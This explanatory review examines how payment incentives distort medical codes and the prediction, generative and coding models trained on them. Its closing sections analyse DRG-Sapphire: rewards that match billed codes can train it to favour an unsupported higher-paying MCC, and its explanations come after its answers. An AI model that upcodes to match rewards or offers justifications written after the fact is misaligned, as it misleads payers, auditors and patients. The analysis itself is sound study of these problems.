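These results show a coding effect (similar patients get different codes in different places), but they do not show that payment caused it. Although the hospitals are in countries with different payment systems, Guo and colleagues had no payment data. They note that the hospitals may also differ in record software and in how they prepare data for research. Stanford also tested its patients more often, which gave its doctors more chances to find an abnormal result. In the formula, z could stand for any of these differences, and a model trained on the codes would learn it in the same way.

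### Codes that arrive after the outcome

Developers also use codes as inputs, often to predict an outcome that is hard to dispute, such as death. Payment can still distort such a model, even when every death in the training data is real, because the same code can mean different things in different places. In the two-hospital example, suppose that 20% of patients with the disease die and 2% of the others do. Among coded patients, 17.7% would die at Hospital A and 14.0% at Hospital B, where more of the coded patients never had the disease. A model trained at A would therefore overestimate the risk of death for coded patients at B.

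Timing causes a second problem. The hospital finalises its codes after discharge, so a model that uses them to predict events during the same stay has information that no doctor would have had at the time. This is a form of label leakage. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much it can inflate results. Using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, they trained three standard types of model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, with no vital signs, test results or drugs.

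The models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that used the same database and much more information about each patient. The strongest predictors in one of them included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Predicting death from a code for brain death is useless on the ward, because staff already know the patient is brain-dead.

Many studies have used billed codes to predict outcomes that occur before the codes are assigned. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed frequently cited studies that used MIMIC data and found 92 that predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay. Of these, 37 (40%) used that stay's codes as inputs, although the database's documentation says that coders assign them after discharge. Using only codes flagged as present on admission does not solve the problem, because coders add the flag after they assign the code. The review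 covered only MIMIC studies, so the rate for models built on private hospital data is unknown.

Some codes revealed the outcome less directly. One model relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The researchers suggest that if doctors have time to document a scratched eye, the patient is probably not in great danger. The model may therefore have learned from what doctors chose to record as much as from how ill the patient was.

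The study shows an effect of timing. Billing is one reason the codes exist in this form, but the study did not test whether higher payment changed which codes appeared. Its results do suggest that payment could matter, because one of the models relied heavily on codes for acute respiratory failure, severe sepsis and brain compression, all of which can raise the payment for a stay. If a hospital began a campaign to record them, this model's estimates of the risk of death would probably rise even if the patients were no sicker. Using only codes from earlier stays would remove most of the leakage but not the influence of payment.

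### "Billing pollution" in pancreatic cancer prediction

Pancreatic cancer is rare and usually found late, so researchers have tried to identify people at high risk from their medical histories. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, trained a model on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. They warn of "billing pollution" in American diagnosis codes, meaning secondary or suspected diagnoses that someone has upcoded to justify a costly procedure or raise a payment.

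Zheng and colleagues report that nearly half of their cases would have been false if they had counted everyone with a pancreatic cancer code, though they do not show the data. They instead required each case to appear in the VA's cancer registry, where trained staff check the records by hand.

*A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* (Placido, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that 94.9% of the pancreatic cancer patients in the VA registry also had a code for the disease, but only 32.4% of the patients with a code were in the registry. When a disease is rare, codes can capture most true cases and still be unreliable. If one patient in 1,000 has the cancer and coders record 95% of true cases, wrongly coding 0.2% of the other patients makes about two-thirds of the codes false.

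Upcoding is only one possible source of those extra codes, and Placido and colleagues do not mention it. They list errors, visits to investigate a suspected cancer, codes for a past cancer, and patients whose cancer care took place outside the VA. Patients in the last group had the disease, so a missing registry entry does not always mean a false code. The VA is also unlikely to show the strongest effects of billing, because it runs mainly on a federal budget and its clinicians usually have less to gain from an extra code than those at a hospital paid by diagnosis-related group (DRG).

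Zheng and colleagues also added prescriptions to the model's inputs, partly because they expected financial motives to affect prescriptions less than diagnoses. For predicting cancer within three years, excluding data from the last three months before diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.789 with diagnosis codes alone, 0.763 with prescriptions alone and 0.822 with both. The gain is consistent with prescriptions correcting for distortions from billing, but it is equally consistent with accurate codes, because prescriptions add information about how severe a disease is and how doctors are treating it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether prescriptions help more for diagnoses that raise payments than for diagnoses that do not.

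Placido and colleagues first built their model on Danish records, where it had an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting cancer within three years. The AUROC fell to 0.71 when they applied the model unchanged to American veterans, and a version trained from scratch on the veterans' records reached 0.78. The median Danish patient had 22 disease codes over 23 years, while the median veteran had 188 over 12 years.

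The researchers list billing among the plausible reasons for the drop, along with how often doctors record diagnoses and when people seek care. The patients were also different, since 86% of the veterans were men. Denmark has payment incentives too, because its patient registry is also used to reimburse hospitals. The comparison shows that a model trained on one country's codes can fail in another, but not how much of the failure was due to payment. "Billing pollution" is still a reasonable hypothesis, but neither project measured it.

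### Orders, charges and the cost of care

Earlier work had shown that a model can perform well by learning what the health system does to patients. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. Its model received basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus the charges from the first calendar day. Charges are the entries for each test, drug and service that a hospital uses to prepare its bill. The model had no test results, vital signs or notes.

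The charges model reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. A leading model that used complete electronic records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77. The comparison is only approximate, because the leading model came from two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. The charges model had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. Even so, the list of things staff had ordered provided much of the predictive power.

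A charge for a test can help predict a patient's outcome because it reflects a doctor's decision to order the test. Doctors order troponin, a blood test for heart damage, when they suspect a heart attack, so a troponin charge predicts a worse outcome before anyone has seen the result. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack, but a model that sees only the charge will still rate the patient as high-risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe such models as looking over the clinician's shoulder.

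This is a care-process effect, in which the model learns from clinicians' actions rather than directly from the patient's body. Using billing data does not by itself make it a payment effect. A charge for a blood test usually means that someone did the test, and the researchers did not examine whether prices influenced the orders.

Prediction models can also use cost as the label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that estimated patients' health risks. According to the summary in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (Campbell, Bose and Masino, 2024), the algorithm was biased against Black patients because it used healthcare costs as a proxy for health. The American system spends less on Black patients than on white patients, and Black patients are less likely to seek and obtain care for their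 health problems.

A simple equation shows why:

expected cost = medical need × spending per unit of need

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the health system spends $10,000 a year on one and $7,000 on the other because the second has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needier because it uses cost to measure need. Checking the cost records against the bills would not reveal this problem, since the records are accurate.

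Obermeyer's case concerns unequal spending and access to care, and does not show that clinicians changed a diagnosis to earn more. It also shows how a model can serve an institution's goal instead of a medical one, since an insurer has its own reasons to predict costs and may find the model accurate for that purpose.

### The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

Epic, the record-software company, released a model in 2018 that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested it on their own patients. One of them objected in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied only on billing codes to decide who had sepsis, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Sepsis codes were risky labels because they had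 missed most true cases and their use had risen much faster than the disease.

Other hospitals also found that the model performed worse than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and calculated an AUROC of 0.65, below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Results varied greatly between hospitals.

Another weakness was that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often start because they already suspect an infection. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers analysed the model's scores for 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports that the AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted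 predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than guessing, when they counted only those made before the first signs of treatment.

An antibiotic order already exists when the model makes its prediction, so using it is not strictly label leakage. But a warning that depends on the doctor's suspicion comes too late to help that doctor. These figures show a care-process effect. None of the evaluations measured how much of the poor performance came from the billing codes rather than from the inputs or differences between hospitals, so the model's history is weak evidence of a payment effect.

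Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses a more flexible type of model, and each health system can adjust it to its own past patients. Its label is now Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines signs of infection with signs of failing organs, instead of a billing code (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

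*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and the first had 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's AUROC also fell much less, to between 0.80 and 0.90, for predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. It still produced many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

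Epic has used these results in its defence, saying in a statement reported by Vaidya that the studies in the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models. That is a fair point about the current product, but many hospitals were slow to switch. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

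The improvement does not prove that billing codes were the main fault, because Epic changed the label, inputs, model type and local training all at once. A clinical label also still depends on clinicians' behaviour. In the four-system study, patients counted as having sepsis only if they had a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counted as not having it. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later made the alert look correct, although Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

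Dutta and colleagues showed how much the choice of sepsis definition matters. They ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared its scores with three computable definitions.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting to Medicare | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
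| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients and the model's scores were the same in every row. The model's AUROC was not even highest for the definition used to label its training data. Readers can therefore learn little from an AUROC about how well a model detects a disease unless they know how the researchers decided who had it.

### When a ranking is good enough

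Developers who use codes can argue that a model often doesn't need accurate probabilities. If a hospital can offer scans to 1,000 people, it only has to find the 1,000 at highest risk. By the formula, the patients most likely to be coded are also the most likely to be ill, as long as coding error rates are the same for everyone and patients with the condition are more likely to get the code than patients without it.

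The pancreatic cancer models show that codes can be useful in this way. Placido and colleagues applied the Danish model to American veterans without retraining it, and the 1,000 people it ranked highest out of a million were about 57 times as likely to develop the cancer within three years as people chosen at random. Retraining raised the figure to about 80. The registry had confirmed the American cases, so the model was not merely predicting coding errors. The veterans' codes still contained a great deal of medical information, despite any distortion from billing or other habits.

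Guo and colleagues checked whether hospital units, such as wards, with more abnormal laboratory results also had more of the matching codes, and found that this differed between hospitals. At Stanford, such units generally did have more of the codes, with rank correlations between 0.51 for low sodium and 0.87 for low white cell count, where 1 would mean an identical order. In Toronto the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.36, so for some conditions the codes gave almost no indication of which units had the most affected children.

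A model that ranks patients well at two hospitals can also need a different alert threshold at each. In the four-system study of Epic's second version, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that used another hospital's threshold could therefore miss many patients or give its staff too many alarms. That study used clinical labels, so the differences did not come from billing codes, but payment-driven differences in coding would cause the same problem.

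The reply is weakest when a model compares patients whose codes come from different payment settings. In the two-hospital example, each hospital could safely use the model to choose among its own patients, as long as its coding errors did not also vary by insurer. But if an insurer used the same model to divide 100 specialist nurses between the hospitals in proportion to predicted illness, it would send about 66 to Hospital B and 34 to Hospital A, although both hospitals have the same number of sick patients.

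## Models trained to continue the medical record

Each prediction model described so far predicts one outcome that a developer chose, such as whether a patient has sepsis. Generative models of medical events instead learn from the whole sequence of a record to predict the next event, such as a blood test, a prescription or a diagnosis code. Developers don't have to choose a label, because each event serves as the label for the events before it. These models therefore take billing codes as input and also learn to generate them.

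### From a record to simulated futures

Developers first turn the record into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one. In a medical event model, it may stand for a type of visit, a drug, a test result or a stretch of time. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, describe Comet, a model from Epic. In a simplified version of its format, the stay of the woman with pneumonia might begin like this:

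> hospital stay starts, cough, heart failure, acute on chronic systolic, white cell count, top tenth of results, antibiotic, one day passes

Comet splits a diagnosis code into as many as three tokens. The ICD code for acute on chronic systolic heart failure is I50.23, so the model writes "I50" for heart failure and then "23" for the type. If the heart failure is chronic but not acute, the second token is "22", and if nobody specified the type, it is "9". With h for everything earlier in the record, the probability of the full code is a product:

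P(I50.23 | h) = P(I50 | h) × P(23 | h, I50)

For this patient, the second token can more than double the payment. It is also the part of the code a documentation query is most likely to change.

During training, the model assigns a probability q to every possible next token, and the training program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss, which training tries to lower, is

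loss = −log q(actual next token | h)

added up over the whole record. A model has a low loss if it gave high probabilities to the events that followed.

To forecast a patient's future, the trained model picks a next token at random according to its own probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats the process until the simulated period ends. It generates many such timelines for the same patient. If a diabetes code appears in 12 of 60 timelines, the estimated risk is 20%. Because the timelines are simulated records, this is the estimated chance that someone will enter a diabetes code.

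### A diagnosis that returns every January

Suppose a share p(k | h) of patients with history h have token k next, and a model predicts k with probability q(k | h). The model's average loss for these patients is −Σ p(k | h) log q(k | h), which is lowest when q equals p. The best next-token predictor therefore gives each code the probability that people record it next, whether for medical or financial reasons.

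In an invented example, a man who lost a leg years ago has a Medicare Advantage plan. Medicare pays his insurer extra for the amputation only if a clinician records it again each calendar year, so his clinic reviews his chronic conditions at the first visit every January. It records the amputation at 90% of these January visits and at 10% of visits later in the year, although the leg is missing at all of them. A model with the lowest possible loss would predict the amputation code with 90% probability in January and 10% in July.

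A second man has the same amputation but is in traditional Medicare, and his clinic records it at 40% of January visits. If a model cannot distinguish the two men, its best prediction is 65% for both, and its average loss is 0.65. If it can, it predicts 90% and 40%, and the loss falls to 0.50. Training therefore favours using anything in the record that distinguishes the men, even though their medical condition is the same. The model does not need data on who insures them, because a code that appeared in each of the last four Januaries will probably appear in the fifth.

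This argument applies only to habits that the model can predict from the record. If clinics recorded the amputation at random, the model could learn only the average rate. Real models also have limited size and data, so they only approximate the best predictor.

### Comet's data, tasks and limits

Comet's training and test data come from Cosmos, a pool of records from 310 mostly American health systems that use Epic's software. After filtering, the data cover 118 million adults, 8.5 billion visits and 115 billion medical events between January 2012 and April 2025. The largest Comet model has 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

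The diagnosis tokens are ICD codes. Waxler and colleagues do not list every source of these codes, but their methods mention both encounter diagnoses, which clinicians attach to a visit, and billing diagnoses. Their data-quality figures also count diagnoses from the problem list, a running summary of a patient's conditions. The procedure tokens are billed codes and include the level of service. Comet keeps the 1,500 most common procedure codes, which almost certainly include the visit-level codes 99213 and 99214. So it can learn to predict how a doctor will bill a visit as well as what the doctor will do.

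Comet has no token for the patient's insurer or for the calendar month. Its tokens for elapsed time could still let it learn that a code tends to recur about a year after it last appeared. The only date in the record is a five-year period given at the start, so the model can infer only roughly which year's payment rules applied to a visit.

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks without training it further for any of them. Most concern disease, such as the risk of a stroke within three years or of an asthma flare-up. Others are operational and involve forecasting how much a patient will use the health system.

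| Operational task | Measure | Comet, largest version | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.770 | 0.718 |
| Length of hospital stay | Average error in days | 2.85 | 3.34 |
| Office visits in the next year | Average error in visits | 1.71 | 2.36 |

Across all the tasks, the largest version generally matched or beat models built for a single purpose. But it did worse on every diagnosis outcome for patients taking cholesterol drugs, and the researchers could not explain why.

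A hospital paid by diagnosis-related group (DRG) has a financial interest in short stays, so a forecast of length of stay can serve the hospital as well as the patient. Comet derives this forecast and its medical forecasts from the same simulated timelines. This makes it useful for both financial and medical purposes, but it is not evidence that the model is biased towards either.

For most of the disease tasks, the correct answers were themselves codes. To count a new chronic disease, the researchers required its code at two outpatient visits, or at one emergency visit or admission. This rule helps exclude codes that a doctor entered once while investigating a suspected disease, but not unsupported diagnoses that a clinic re-enters every January.

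The researchers also checked whether simulated timelines looked realistic by comparing how often each event appeared in them and in the same patients' real records. The frequencies agreed closely. For diagnoses, however, the comparison used only the first three characters of each code, so it could not show whether Comet writes "acute on chronic" heart failure too often. Even a comparison of full codes would have measured agreement with the hospitals' coding rather than with the patients' actual conditions. The same limit applies to *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026), which reports a correlation above 0.98 between simulated and real event frequencies. That model's final round of training used only records from 2022 to match recent clinical practice, which would also have matched it to recent coding practice.

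Waxler and colleagues list several limits of Comet, including errors in documentation, missing care from other health systems, the loss of detail when test results become tokens, and disease definitions that "do not always correspond directly" to real events. They do not mention payment. An appendix compares results across demographic groups but not across insurers.

### Repeated codes at New York University

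A code that repeats from visit to visit also makes a model look better than it is. Researchers at New York University (NYU) found this problem while training models on the records of 1.29 million patients from the university's hospitals and clinics. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller study of a model called RAVEN. Both versions predict the diagnoses, drugs and tests at the next visit as a whole set, because events within a visit often have no meaningful order.

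Once a doctor has recorded diabetes or high blood pressure, the code tends to reappear at nearly every visit, so a model can score well by copying old diagnoses forward without predicting any new disease. To measure this, the researchers took the patients who developed a condition and whom the model flagged at some point. They calculated the share flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis and called it the on-time ratio.

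They also reduced the incentive to copy. If a code has already appeared c times in the patient's history, RAVEN multiplies its contribution to the loss by

weight = λᶜ

where λ is between 0 and 1, and a minimum keeps the weight from vanishing. With λ at 0.5, the amputation code has a weight of 1/16 on its fifth appearance. The weight applies only when the code does appear, so it also lowers the best prediction. If the true chance of the code is p and the weight is w, the loss is lowest at

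q = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

For a p of 90% and a w of 1/16, that is 36%. The model now gains little by predicting the January code, but its output is no longer the probability of the code.

For heart attacks, the on-time ratio nearly doubled as λ fell from 1 (no down-weighting) to 0.25, but scores that counted repeated events dropped. When Gao and colleagues tested only first diagnoses of seven conditions, setting λ to 0.5 raised the average AUROC from 0.772 to 0.780 over two years and from 0.751 to 0.752 over five. Repetition had therefore inflated the general scores much more than it had harmed the prediction of new disease.

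The weighting reflects how often a code has appeared, not why, so it does not correct for billing. It treats a lifelong illness under active treatment the same as a doubtful diagnosis that a clinic renews for payment. A code's first appearance keeps its full weight, even if the diagnosis came from an insurer's home visit and nobody ever treated it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the first recorded diagnosis is only a proxy for the true start of a disease. They defined most diseases by sets of diagnosis and drug codes, which makes the labels less dependent on any single billing code.

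Other design choices can change how much billing detail a model learns. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (Redekop, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 2.4 million patients from the University of California, Los Angeles, and cut every diagnosis code to its first three characters. The model cannot distinguish "heart failure" from "acute on chronic systolic heart failure", so it cannot learn when hospitals choose the better-paid wording. Shortening the codes also removes a real medical distinction. The model can still learn which patients get an obesity code at all. In predicting the next visit, its precision was 61% and its recall was 52%, but these figures do not separate new events from repeated ones.

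Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025), in *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*, sampled event types for training in proportion to the square root of their frequency, so a type 100 times as common as another appeared only 10 times as often. This keeps routine blood tests from crowding out diagnoses. It does not change the balance between diagnoses that pay well and those that pay poorly, because both belong to the same type.

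### Payment categories and insurance claims

Some models are trained more directly on payment information. Renc and colleagues introduced ETHOS in *Zero shot health trajectory prediction using transformer* (2024), and Comet's developers adapted several of its methods for turning records into tokens. ETHOS includes tokens for DRGs, so it learns to predict the payment category of a stay along with other events. It cannot distinguish a sicker patient from fuller coding based on a past DRG alone.

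Other developers train on insurance claims, which usually cover more people than hospital records but contain less detail. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023) reviewed 84 models published before March 2023, several of which used claims. One source of claims, the American MarketScan database, covered 170 million patients. Wornow, Xu and colleagues, who wrote the review, warned that models that rely heavily on codes are harder to use at health systems with different coding practices.

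*A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent claims model that uses diagnosis and drug codes from 2.3 million patients at 32 hospitals. Part of the data comes from the Diagnosis Procedure Combination system, Japan's counterpart to DRGs. The researchers hid 15% of the tokens in each record and trained the model to fill them in from the events on both sides, rather than to predict the next event. The argument about the January code applies here too, because the lowest loss again comes from matching what people recorded.

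Aratake and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters. The loss fell with each increase in size, but performance on practical tasks did not always improve. The two largest models were best at predicting disease, while prediction of new prescriptions stopped improving at 11 million parameters. The researchers suggest that guidelines make prescriptions regular enough for a smaller model to learn. Payment rules could similarly make some diagnosis codes regular, but the researchers did not examine this.

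The researchers list as a limitation that the Japanese data contain no laboratory values, vital signs or notes. With laboratory values, a model could learn that some anaemia codes follow a very low blood count and others a nearly normal one. In claims alone, the only signs that a diagnosis was real are other billed events, such as a prescription or a later visit.

### Language models trained on clinical notes

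A model can learn billing habits from the wording of notes even if its training data contain no billing codes. Of the 84 models that Wornow and colleagues reviewed, 50 were language models for clinical or biomedical text. Almost all of those trained on clinical notes used a single database, MIMIC-III, which holds about 2 million intensive care notes from the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-IV. Staff wrote the notes between 2001 and 2012, when Medicare still tied many payments to the number of documented items. However, doctors often bill intensive care by time, so the item counts probably mattered less there than in a clinic.

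NYUTron, an earlier NYU model, shows how one base model can serve both medical and financial purposes. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on the health system's notes, then tuned copies of it to predict five things: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, length of stay, a score for the patient's other illnesses, and whether the insurer would deny the claim.

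One base model could be tuned to predict both a patient's death and an insurer's refusal to pay, which shows that notes contain information about both. This does not mean that the base model leaned toward either outcome, because each tuned copy learned from its own labels. For example, a statement that the doctor expects the patient to stay two midnights might help predict a denial but be of little use in predicting death.

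About half the text in American notes may duplicate earlier text. A sentence that appears in ten notes counts ten times in the training loss. A model can also lower its loss by copying phrases from earlier in the chart, much as an event model repeats old codes. If notes from one patient are in both the training and the test data, the model may already have been trained on the test answers.

The clearest measurements of how duplicate text affects language models come from ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), found that removing duplicates made models reproduce memorised text about ten times less often. The models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. In a clinical chart, though, a repeated sentence may be a warning about an allergy the patient still has. Wornow and colleagues list "highly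 repetitive content" among the reasons that a high score on tests based on clinical text is weak evidence of a model's value to a hospital.

Removing duplicates would not remove the influence of payment rules. Suppose a template adds "ears, nose and throat normal" to a thousand notes, and in most cases nobody examined the patient's ears. Deduplication might reduce them to one, but the remaining copy would still describe an examination that probably never took place. A model trained on the deduplicated notes would write the phrase less often than one trained on the originals, but neither would learn when the examination had happened.

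### Whether more data cures the problem

None of the Comet, NYU, UCLA or Japanese studies tested for payment effects. They did not compare similar patients with different insurers or check whether predictions shifted when the payment for a diagnosis changed. The claim that these models copy billing habits is therefore an inference from how training works, supported by the models' close match to recorded frequencies. The size of the effect is unknown.

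Many people hope that errors in records will matter less as datasets grow. Comet provides the best evidence for the benefits of scale. Its loss fell predictably as the researchers increased the model's size and training data, and as the loss fell, its performance improved on nearly every medical task they examined. More data also helped RAVEN, whose average AUROC for predicting disease over five years rose from 0.723 to 0.752 when Gao and colleagues used all their training records instead of a tenth of them.

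But as with the earlier prediction models, more data does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. In the two-hospital example, 10% of Hospital B's patients had the disease and 13.5% had the code. An estimate of the coding rate from 100 patients would typically be off by about 3.4 percentage points, and one from a million patients by about 0.03 points. The larger sample's estimate would be very close to 13.5%, which is still 3.5 points above the true rate of illness.

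Comet's results fit this pattern. The researchers measured the gap between simulated and real event frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is a perfect match. Between the smallest and largest versions, the gap fell from 0.311 to 0.281 for diagnoses and from 0.311 to 0.264 for billed procedures. The largest version reproduced the record more closely, including any billing habits it contained.

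A better argument for scale is that a large dataset contains laboratory results, drugs and deaths as well as codes, and a larger model may use them to distinguish patients who have the coded disease from those whose code has little evidence to support it. Larger Comet models did better at predicting long-term blood sugar in people with diabetes, and a blood sugar result does not depend on what a coder wrote. Scale could therefore help a model learn both medicine and billing habits more accurately. But when someone asks the model for the chance of a diagnosis code, its training still favours the answer that matches the coding.

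Pooling records from many hospitals helps with local habits only if the model cannot identify a patient's hospital. Otherwise it can learn each hospital's habits separately, as in the January example. Pooling helps even less with incentives that hospitals share, because Medicare's payment rules apply across the country.

Comet's tests would not reveal the problem either, because Waxler and colleagues tested it on a random tenth of their patients, who came from the same health systems and years as the training patients. Redekop and colleagues trained on records from before 2022 and tested on later ones, so they could have checked whether a model fails after a payment rule changes, but they did not.

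## Models trained and rewarded to assign billing codes

A medical event model learns to predict billing codes along with tests, drugs and deaths, while a coding model learns only to assign the codes. Developers train a coding model to produce the codes for a claim from a clinical note, so its behaviour depends heavily on which codes they count as correct. Most use the codes that a hospital billed, some use the judgement of experts, and a few have begun to measure success in revenue.

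### How DRG-Sapphire learned to match bills

DRG-Sapphire, the model from the Mayo Clinic and University of Illinois project, reads the "brief hospital course" and predicts the diagnosis-related group (DRG) that the hospital billed. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model that had probably seen few hospital records or bills. When they tried reinforcement learning alone, the model soon adopted the required layout but produced no correct DRGs to reward.

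They therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate reasoning that the original Qwen model had written. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* shows that the prompt for that reasoning contained the billed DRG but told Qwen to assume it did not yet know the answer.

The Qwen model wrote these explanations to justify a DRG it had already been given. If the hospital billed a major complication or comorbidity (MCC) that the summary does not support, the model still had to explain why the stay belonged in the higher DRG. An expert who inspected the examples found the logic sound but factual errors frequent, including mistakes about which conditions count as an MCC. Such a mistake could connect a summary to a DRG that the summary does not support, although the researchers did not measure how often this happened.

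In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote eight answers for each stay, and a program scored them against the bill. The best version used 90% of the training cases for imitation and 10% for reinforcement learning. It gave the billed DRG for 54.8% of the test stays, compared with 53.9% for the earlier DRG-LLaMA, which gives no explanations. It matched the billed principal diagnosis in 64.4% of stays and the billed complication status in 59.9%.

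Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. In a version that used half the data for imitation, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 44.6% to 52.8%, but the share of stays for which at least one of eight answers was correct fell from 75.3% to 64.2%. The imitation stage therefore largely determines which answers the rewards can reinforce, and its examples came from a model that had already been given the bill.

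### Explanations that follow the answer

During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly stated the DRG first and explained it afterwards. The researchers tried to reverse this by deducting half a point when a DRG appeared within the first 50 tokens. In trials on a fifth of the data, this penalty lowered accuracy from 38.5% to 35.5%. Training the model to weigh three possible DRGs before choosing lowered it to 30.2%. The researchers suggest that the model predicts better when it answers directly, using knowledge that is hard to put into words.

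A language model generates text in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. An auditor can still check the explanation against the chart, but it is weak evidence of how the model chose the DRG.

The researchers print two outputs for the same patient, who had chest pain and myopericarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle and the sac around it. Both outputs assign the same payment category, the DRG "other circulatory system diagnoses" with a complication or comorbidity (CC), but they count different conditions as the CC. The version that answers first counts a mildly widened aorta. The version that reasons first counts the myopericarditis, which is wrong because it has already named that as the principal diagnosis, and a CC ordinarily has to be a secondary one.

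Four physicians in hospital leadership roles rated the final model's explanations for 30 cases, with a median of 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy. But they were instructed to judge accuracy by agreement with the DRG rules, and helpfulness with "DRG optimization" in mind. They were not asked whether the patient really had the conditions in the explanation.

### A reward for an unsupported MCC

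The researchers compared three ways of scoring an answer. All of them also deducted two points for an answer in the wrong layout.

| The model's answer | Strict | Balanced | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same DRG as the bill | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the principal diagnosis matches | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Only the CC or MCC status matches | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Not a valid DRG | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The strict reward gave the best accuracy in the trials, and the final model used it. Suppose the summary for the woman with pneumonia describes stable "chronic systolic heart failure", which is a CC, and nothing that supports an MCC. If the hospital billed DRG 193, the category with an MCC, the model scores 2 for answering DRG 193 and 0 for answering DRG 194, the valid code that the summary supports.

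Training does not use these scores directly. It compares each answer with the others for the same stay:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight answers) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight answers are DRG 193 and six are DRG 194, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.866. The two DRG 193 answers, which match the bill, each have an advantage of (2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.866, or about +1.73, and the other six each have an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes DRG 193 more likely and DRG 194 less likely for summaries like this one. This result follows from the formula, but the researchers do not report such a case.

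If only one of the eight matched, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare match is reinforced more strongly. If none matched, all eight advantages would be zero and the reward would have no effect. The researchers also left out stays that an earlier run had consistently failed to match, which they considered too hard. This filter probably removed some unsupported bills, along with correct bills for complicated patients.

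Partial credit would not help in this example. Under the dense reward, DRG 194 would earn 1.5 points for the correct principal diagnosis, half a point less than DRG 193. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the smaller gap, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The researchers also tried a version without the division, in which partial credit would make the push towards the billed code a quarter as strong as under the strict reward.

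A patient may have an MCC that the summary doesn't mention, because the brief hospital course can leave out a condition that a progress note documents. In that case the hospital billed correctly, but the summary given to the model lacks the evidence for the code. Training then teaches the model to predict an MCC from whatever usually accompanies one, and that prediction may be wrong for the next patient.

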